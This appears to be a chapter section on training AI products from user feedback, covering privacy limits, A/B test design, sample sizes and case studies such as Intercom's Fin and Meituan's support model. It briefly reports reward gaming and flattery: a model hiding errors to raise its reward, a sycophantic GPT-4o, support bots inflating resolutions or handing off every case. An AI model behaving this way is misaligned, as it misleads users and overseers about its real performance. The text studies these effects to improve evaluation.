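Regulators have set a firmer limit on training with private messages. An AI agent with access to someone's email can also read messages from other people, who have not consented. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train on such messages and have now committed not to. The commission considers this kind of training a breach of European law. The rule would matter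 for the coding assistant once a shop owner connected a mailbox containing customers' complaints about double charges.

Ten developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, changed or promised to change their data practices after Britain's Information Commissioner's Office intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. The regulator also conceded that current training practices present "technical challenges" for complying with data protection law.

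### Training on words and training on rewards

A model can memorise private text from the conversations it is trained on. Training it to predict a conversation makes every token more probable, including a password that appears nowhere else. Another user might later get the model to complete the password by typing the words that preceded it. OpenAI and Anthropic describe steps to reduce or obscure personal data before training, but a filter can miss a secret in an unusual form.

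Training on a reward may expose less. The two kinds of update follow different gradients:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is what the user wrote, *y* is the model's answer and *A* is the advantage. The left gradient makes the user's own words more probable. The right gradient changes only how the model answers them, and the user's reaction affects it only through *A*. A verdict of kept or deleted carries at most one bit of information, which is too little to reveal a random 16-digit number, since that carries about 53 bits.

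The assistant's answer can still reveal a secret. If the assistant copies the shop's database password into a patch and the owner keeps the patch, training with a positive advantage makes the model more likely to output that password. The company can prevent this by detecting secrets in answers and leaving those tokens out of the update. Methods that learn from more of the user's text, such as Tencent's Echo, need more protection. To measure the remaining risk, a company can put invented passwords into test conversations, train on them and then try to extract them from the model.

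Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The company limits each account's total effect on training and adds random noise, so that for any set *S* of possible trained models,

$$P(S\mid\text{account included})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(S\mid\text{account left out})$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. This also limits what one attacker can do. For forty accounts acting together, however, the factor grows to *e*⁴, or about 55, which guarantees very little. The noise also makes the model less accurate, especially for small groups of users.

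### When business customers are missing

Respecting people's choices leaves gaps in the data. Suppose the coding assistant can write either a quick patch or a careful one with tests, and consumers account for 60% of its tasks. The success rates below are invented.

| | Consumers | Businesses | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Careful patch | 70% | 75% | 72% |

If business accounts are left out, the quick patch earns more reward, so training favours it. The company's data show a clear improvement because success among consumers rises from 70% to 80%, but success across all customers falls from 72% to 64%.

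Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 tasks come from businesses, and the businesses that opt in supply 2% of those, or 800 tasks. The company can count each of the 800 fifty times to represent all 40,000. That sample is large enough to reveal a difference as large as the one in the table, but the businesses that share data may be small firms with little confidential information. A bank that has switched off ratings contributes nothing, and weighting cannot recover what its programmers needed. If the company can use a chat only when the user rates it, the sample is also skewed towards people who choose to give ratings. Defences against attack create similar gaps, since a rule that ignores new accounts also ignores beginners.

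The company can fill part of the gap without taking its customers' conversations. It can pay engineers to write tasks that resemble business work, or train a separate version for one customer under a contract. It can also ask businesses to count results on their own computers and send back only totals, such as "we kept 30 of 40 careful patches and 16 of 40 quick ones." Those totals contain none of the bank's code but would give the company enough evidence not to release the quick version to everyone.

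## Testing whether real-world reliability improved

Suppose the maker of the coding assistant trains on retained patches for three months, and the share of patches that customers keep rises from 80% to 84%. The rise could also have come from better search tools added in those months, or from customers learning to write clearer requests. An A/B test rules out the clearer requests, because both groups of customers have had the same time to learn. It rules out the search tools only if both versions of the assistant have them.

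### Choosing the comparison

The best comparison is with the same model trained without user signals. One group of customers gets the old checkpoint. Two other groups get checkpoints with the same amount of extra training on the same requests, one rewarded only by hidden tests and the other by both hidden tests and user signals. If the bug stays fixed for a month in 70%, 73% and 74% of cases respectively, user signals contributed one of the four percentage points gained. Comparing only the first and third groups would attribute all four points to user signals.

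In Meta's test of heart reactions, Han and colleagues came close to this design by training three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Most companies compare whole products instead. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), for example, A/B tests a customer-support agent's knowledge base, tools and trained model together, so the result can't show how much the training contributed.

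Before the test starts, the company should choose a main outcome that the reward did not use. If the reward was survival for a week, survival for two weeks is too similar, because a model that hides its errors raises both. Duplicate payments in the shop's own records are a better measure, because hiding an error doesn't remove them. If there are no such records, engineers can review patches without knowing which version of the model wrote them.

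The test should assign each user, rather than each request, to a version of the model. Otherwise the same programmer will use both versions, and one may work on code that the other has damaged. Programmers in the same organisation also share code, so a company that sells to teams should assign whole organisations. In Meta's advertising test, Jiang and colleagues assigned advertisers at random and added up each advertiser's clicks over ten weeks before comparing the groups.

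Response speed can also distort the result. Fergal Reid, chief AI officer of Intercom, told the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that slower answers from its customer-service agent, Fin, almost always lead to more resolved cases, including more that the customer confirms are resolved. Reid suggested that customers may think the bot has worked harder when they have to wait. A version that writes longer answers could therefore look better because it is slower. To check, the company can add a group that gets the faster version with an artificial delay.

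### How many cases a test needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the usual rate and *d* is the difference the company wants to detect. The standard error of the difference between two groups of *n* cases is √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, *d* has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). Solving for *n* gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7, which statisticians round to 16.

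| Outcome | Usual rate | Change to detect | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeds | 80% | 2% relative (1.6 points) | 10,000 |
| Support case resolved | 72% | 0.1 points | 3.2 million |
| User leaves a heart | 0.1% | 10% relative (0.01 points) | 1.6 million |
| Serious failure | 0.01% | Doubling | 240,000 |

In the last row, *p* is the average of the old and new rates. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of cases needed. Reid says Intercom cares about a tenth of a percentage point, but detecting a difference that small is realistic only for a product with millions of conversations.

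The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but tasks from one customer tend to succeed or fail together. If each customer supplies *m* tasks and the correlation between two tasks from the same customer is ρ, the company has to multiply *n* by

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 11 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, *D* is 2, so each group needs 20,000 tasks instead of 10,000. Assigning whole organisations requires far more tasks. If each organisation supplies 1,000 tasks and the correlation is only 0.02, *D* is about 21, and each group needs 210,000 tasks from 210 organisations. Running the test for twice as long, so that each organisation supplies 2,000 tasks, only reduces the number of organisations per group to 205, because more tasks from the same organisation add little new information.

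A company with 100 business customers therefore can't detect a change this small by assigning organisations, unless it can explain some of the variation between them in advance. Jiang and colleagues did this by adjusting for each advertiser's pre-experiment click rate.

### Meta's heart reactions recalculated

Han and colleagues assigned users at random to the three chatbots but analysed the results as if every prompt were independent. They used one million prompts per group and a heart rate of 0.1% for the baseline. The test statistic is

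$$z=\frac{\hat p_t-\hat p_c}{\sqrt{2\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}}$$

where the numerator is the difference between the two heart rates, *p̂* in the denominator is their average and *N* is the number of prompts in each group. By the usual standard, a result is significant if *z* is above 1.96.

Some people leave hearts often and most never do, so hearts from the same user are not independent. Han and colleagues did not publish the data needed to measure how much this matters. The table shows the results if this effect doubles the variance, which divides *z* by √2.

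| | Moderate model | Aggressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Published lift in hearts | 9.7% | 28% |
| *z* with independent prompts | 2.12 | 5.87 |
| *z* with doubled variance | 1.50 | 4.15 |
| *p*-value with doubled variance | 0.13 | 0.00003 |
| 95% interval with doubled variance | −3% to 22% | 15% to 41% |

The 28% lift would stay significant until the variance was about nine times as large, but the 9.7% lift would lose significance if the variance were 17% larger. With ten prompts per user, a within-user correlation of 0.02 would be enough to increase the variance that much.

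The test was also rather small for the moderate model. If its true lift was 9.7%, one million independent prompts per group gave only a 56% chance of a significant result. Han and colleagues recommend this model as the better balance between hearts and helpfulness, but the well-established gain is for the model with the obvious goodbye problem.

### Keeping a comparison group for months

An ordinary A/B test may end before some effects appear. Users may like a new version because it is new, or may stop checking its work once they trust it. OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o looked good partly because it measured what people liked at the time.

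A company with 100,000 customers can keep a random 2% of them, or 2,000 people, on a frozen version for six months. Because the other group is so large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small one, and the factor of 16 falls to about 8. If the company records one outcome for each customer and the usual success rate is 80%, it can detect a difference of about 2.5 points. Both groups should get the same security fixes and tools. The company also has to count customers who leave, because otherwise a version that drives away customers with difficult problems will seem to succeed more often.

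This arrangement suits a model that changes several times a day because it tests the whole training loop rather than a single checkpoint. Suppose the company releases 30 versions a week and each raises success by 0.05 points. Detecting the difference between one version and the next would take about 10 million tasks per group. After four weeks, the total gain would be six points, and detecting it would take about 700 independent tasks per group.

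Testing every version separately also produces false positives. If a team tests 30 versions a week and each is exactly as good as the one before, about three a month will still pass the usual significance threshold for an improvement.

If the new versions are better, customers in the frozen group miss out on the improvement. Six months is a long time to withhold a large improvement, so the company should decide beforehand what size of gain would end the comparison early. It should use a stricter significance threshold for the early checks, since checking the results every week raises the chance of a false positive.

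### Rare failures and repeated attempts

An assistant can succeed more often and still become less reliable. For example, it might complete 82% of tasks instead of 80%, but expose customers' card details in two of every 10,000 tasks instead of one. Any average would mostly reflect the higher completion rate, but few shop owners would accept the additional leaks in exchange for it.

A company that finds no serious failures in *n* independent cases can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If it reviews 5,000 sessions and finds none, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), experts checked 5,000 live sessions for hallucinations (false statements by the model). The developers also broke down their A/B results by type of request, and staff kept sampling conversations by hand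 every day after the release.

The maker of the coding assistant can learn more from the same amount of reviewing by looking mostly at payment code, deletions and changes to access rights. It then has to weight the results by how common such requests are before estimating an overall rate.

Reliability also means getting the same result when a task is repeated. Two models can each succeed on 80% of attempts even if one succeeds 80% of the time on every task and the other always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

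| | Same chance on every task | Always or never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks that succeed five times out of five | 33% | 80% |
| Tasks that succeed at least once in five | 99.97% | 80% |

A shop owner who runs the same refund job every night is better off with the second model, because its failures are predictable. A programmer who can try again and recognise a good patch may prefer the first. The company can rarely see this difference in live traffic, because users seldom repeat a request exactly. It can measure the difference by running a few hundred real tasks five or ten times each in saved copies of customers' projects, with the customers' permission.

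### Fin and resolved support cases

In customer service, whether a customer needs a human is a natural outcome signal. In March 2026 Intercom released Apex 1.0, a model for Fin that it had trained with reinforcement learning on resolution outcomes. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives its resolution rate as 73.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 71.1%.

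Reid had described the company's training method a month earlier. Intercom trained a separate model to predict whether an answer would resolve a case, then used the prediction as one part of the reward, alongside measures such as the answer's length and use of bullet points. It did not update its language models from live reactions because, Reid said, customer service changes from month to month, not from day to day.

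Intercom A/B tests every new model on both assumed and confirmed resolutions. Confirmed resolutions should not fall, and their ratio to assumed ones should stay roughly constant. Suppose the old model gets 500 assumed and 175 confirmed resolutions, and the new model gets 550 and 175. Confirmed resolutions have not fallen, but the ratio has dropped from 35% to 32%. The 50 extra silent customers may have given up, a danger Reid calls "building a deflection machine".

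The two-point lead over GPT-5.4 is probably too large to be chance, since Fin handles about two million conversations a week. Response time probably doesn't explain the lead either. Apex answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than its nearest rival, and Reid says faster answers usually mean fewer resolutions. But the comparison is with other companies' models, not with the same model before reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't run that comparison either, because Intercom has not named the open model it started from.

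The 65% reduction in hallucinations relative to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would matter most to customers, because a customer can accept a false answer and leave satisfied. According to Fin's page on its models, the successor to Apex 1.0, called Apex 2.0, cut hallucinations by a further 16.5% and raised confirmed resolutions by 8.6%. It also has a stronger base model, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the new training data.

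Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) describes a games company whose resolution rate went from 68% to 75% overnight. This is a before-and-after figure for one customer, and Intercom presumably chose the example because it was impressive.

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution, so it earns more when its software counts more cases as resolved. In Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, Intercom calls it an "inherent conflict of interest" when a vendor's AI grades its own work, especially if billing depends on the grade. It proposes a quality score for every conversation, but Fin's own AI assigns that score, so much of the conflict remains.

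A customer can do a simpler check in about an hour by reading a sample of the tickets. A business owner who did this reported in the forum post *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16 tickets marked as resolved. Correcting for this would lower Fin's resolution rate on that account's 40 tickets from 40% to 17.5%, though one small account is weak evidence of Fin's average rate.

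### A support model trained on its own failures

The Chinese company Meituan measured an outcome that it did not use in training. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meituan's food-delivery business replaced GPT-5.4 with a 31-billion-parameter model for customer service in seven regions. A separate frontier model inspects live conversations around the clock. When a reviewed judgment confirms a failure, the system determines whether the model or something else, such as a broken tool, caused it. If the model is at fault, the system cuts the conversation off at the first wrong decision and writes a repair. The model is then trained by self-distillation, with the repair given only to the teacher.

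| | After initial training | After five updates | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a confirmed failure | 6.42% | 1.97% | 4.60% |
| Success in simulation | 93.0% | 94.1% | Slightly higher |
| User satisfaction relative to GPT-5.4 | −4.6 points | +1.7 points | |

The fall in confirmed failures is large, but inspections of the same kind also supplied the training examples. Satisfaction is the more independent measure, because no customer's rating served as a reward. It improved by 6.3 points relative to GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5.4 as a common reference helps control for changes that affected both models, such as a bad week for deliveries. Testing the first and last versions at the same time would have been a cleaner comparison. The new model's median reply was also 27.7% faster than GPT-5.4's, which may have raised satisfaction by itself.

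Before the five updates, the model had learned only from records of the earlier system. It completed many more simulated cases than the untrained base model but had more confirmed failures than either the base model or GPT-5.4, so a company that tested only completion would have concluded that the model had improved.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues also tried preference optimisation on the same repairs. The model learned to hand customers to a human immediately, and passed 15.1% of simulated cases. A model like that makes few mistakes, so a test has to count unnecessary handovers as well as errors.

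### Tutors and exam results

Tutoring has an unusually good independent outcome, an exam the student takes without the tutor. Jiang and colleagues suggest using students' test scores as a reward for models that write learning material. In an early attempt, Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues trained a small Llama model to prefer replies after which a simulated student was likely to answer correctly (*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, 2025). GPT-4o also scored the replies for teaching quality. The predicted chance that the next answer would be correct rose, but that is much weaker evidence of learning than an exam result.

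An AI tutor can raise students' practice scores without helping them learn. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom had ordinary access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. They scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without the tool. A version instructed to give hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm. Neither version had been trained on students' results. Rewarding a tutor for correct practice answers would push it to behave like the first version, because giving away the answer is the surest way to get a correct one.

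### What companies have published

The table compares the main deployments. Its last column shows measures that the training did not directly reward, except for the chatbot's helpfulness score, which was part of the reward but still fell.

| Deployment | Signal in training | Compared with | Main result | Independent outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta chatbot | Predicted hearts | Same training without hearts | Hearts +28% | No gain shown; helpfulness score −16% |
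| Meta ad texts | Predicted clicks | Imitation-trained model | Click rate +6.7% | Text variations +18.5%; sales unknown |
| Alibaba product titles | Clicks | Existing titles | Clicks +1.11% | Revenue per thousand views +1.02% |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs ratings, among other rewards | Previous version | Testers seemed to like it | Worse: more flattery |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and ignored suggestions | Previous model | Acceptance rate +28% | Unknown |
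| Cursor Composer 1.5 | Users' responses | A/B test | Lasting edits +2.28% | Unknown |
| Tencent code completion | Programmers' finished code | Earlier versions | Acceptance rate 25.7% to 35.7% | Unknown |
| Fin Apex 1.0 | Resolved cases | Other companies' models | 73.1% resolved, compared with 71.1% | Hallucinations −65% relative to Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Meituan support | Reviewed failures | GPT-5.4 | Failures 6.42% to 1.97% | Satisfaction from 4.6 points below to 1.7 above |

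GitHub is omitted because it mainly used code acceptance and retention to choose between models, not as the training reward. For the coding products, we don't know whether the finished software worked. Jackson et al. and Dong et al. both had enough traffic to detect small changes, so this evidence is missing because of what they chose to measure and publish.

Nearly every row is a company's account of its own product. OpenAI published its failure after the public had already noticed it, and a company whose training loop achieved nothing has little reason to write a paper. This selection inflates the average published gain. Suppose many companies test updates that each improve success by one point, with a standard error of one point. A measured gain must then be at least 1.96 points to be significant at the 5% level, so if companies publish only significant gains, every published gain will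 be at least about twice the true one.

The companies deserve credit for publishing some unflattering details, including the goodbyes in Han and colleagues' paper and the broken tool calls in Jackson and colleagues'. Readers would learn more if companies announced their tests in advance and reported every result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

### Safety tests for a model that changes every few hours

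A safety evaluation before an ordinary release can take weeks. At Composer's pace, each checkpoint is out of date after about five hours. Some checks can't be finished in that time, however much computing power the company has. The times below are rough.

| Check | Time | Every checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden coding tests and a fixed benchmark | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Security scans and attempts to extract planted passwords | Minutes to hours | Yes |
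| Fixed questions about dangerous requests and flattery, graded by a model | Minutes to hours | Yes |
| Conversations with simulated customers | Hours | Usually |
| Release to 1% of users, with automatic withdrawal | Hours | Yes, for crashes and sudden complaints |
| Engineers' review of 1,500 answers | Days | No |
| A/B test of whether patches last a week | More than a week | No |
| Experts trying to defeat the safeguards | Weeks | No |
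| Long-term comparison group | Months | No |

Cursor runs automatic evaluations before each deployment, but Jackson and colleagues name only CursorBench, so it is unclear how many of the evaluations concern safety.

Simulated customers can catch some faults before real customers encounter them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) recommends them because a live A/B test exposes people to untested changes. Simulated and live scores correlated strongly across four versions of one company's support agents. With so few versions, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so this evidence is encouraging but limited. Gupta (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, also reports a strong correlation at Nubank, a digital bank that made five deployments. Training a model against the same simulated customers could weaken the correlation, as happened with simulated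 users in writing tasks.

A company can combine fast updates with slow tests by fully evaluating one version, the anchor, and then releasing later checkpoints automatically as long as they stay close to the anchor on the fast checks. When a checkpoint drifts too far, or after a month, the company stops and evaluates a new anchor. At five hours per version, a month covers about 144 checkpoints. Each checkpoint has to be compared with the anchor, not the previous checkpoint, for the same reason as with CursorBench scores.

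KL divergence alone is a poor measure of closeness for this purpose. Suppose training completely changes the model's behaviour on one request in 10,000, with a divergence of 5 on those requests and 0 on the rest. The average divergence would be only 0.0005, so a model could start giving harmful advice to a few vulnerable users and still stay well within a limit on the average. The fast checks therefore need many examples of rare and dangerous requests, and the company should keep some of them secret from the people who design the reward.

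Meituan instead accepted slower updates so that it could test each one before release. It updated its model five times, and each candidate had to match the deployed version on a combined score from simulation and inspection. The developers then compared the candidate with GPT-5.4 in a live test, and a person had to approve the release. They also kept the failures used in training separate from the test cases. Because the company's rules for refunds and cancellations keep changing, they built a new simulation test from the latest rules each time and then left it unchanged.

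Some official policies also separate small changes from large ones. The safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which covers the most capable models, provides for lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at set trigger points between full risk assessments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, which the company has since revised, required a comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under such a rule, a company can't avoid a full assessment by dividing one large update into hundreds of small ones.

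Medical regulators go further and ask for the plan beforehand. The US Food and Drug Administration allows the maker of an AI medical device to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes and how the maker will test them. Changes that stay within an authorised plan don't need a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A change that the provider described in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification.

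A coding assistant normally falls outside both regimes, but its maker could follow the same practice. The plan would state which user signals may change the model, which measures may not fall below the anchor's level, and who can stop the loop. Changing the reward would require a new anchor, because a new reward can teach the model to fail in ways the old tests weren't designed to detect.
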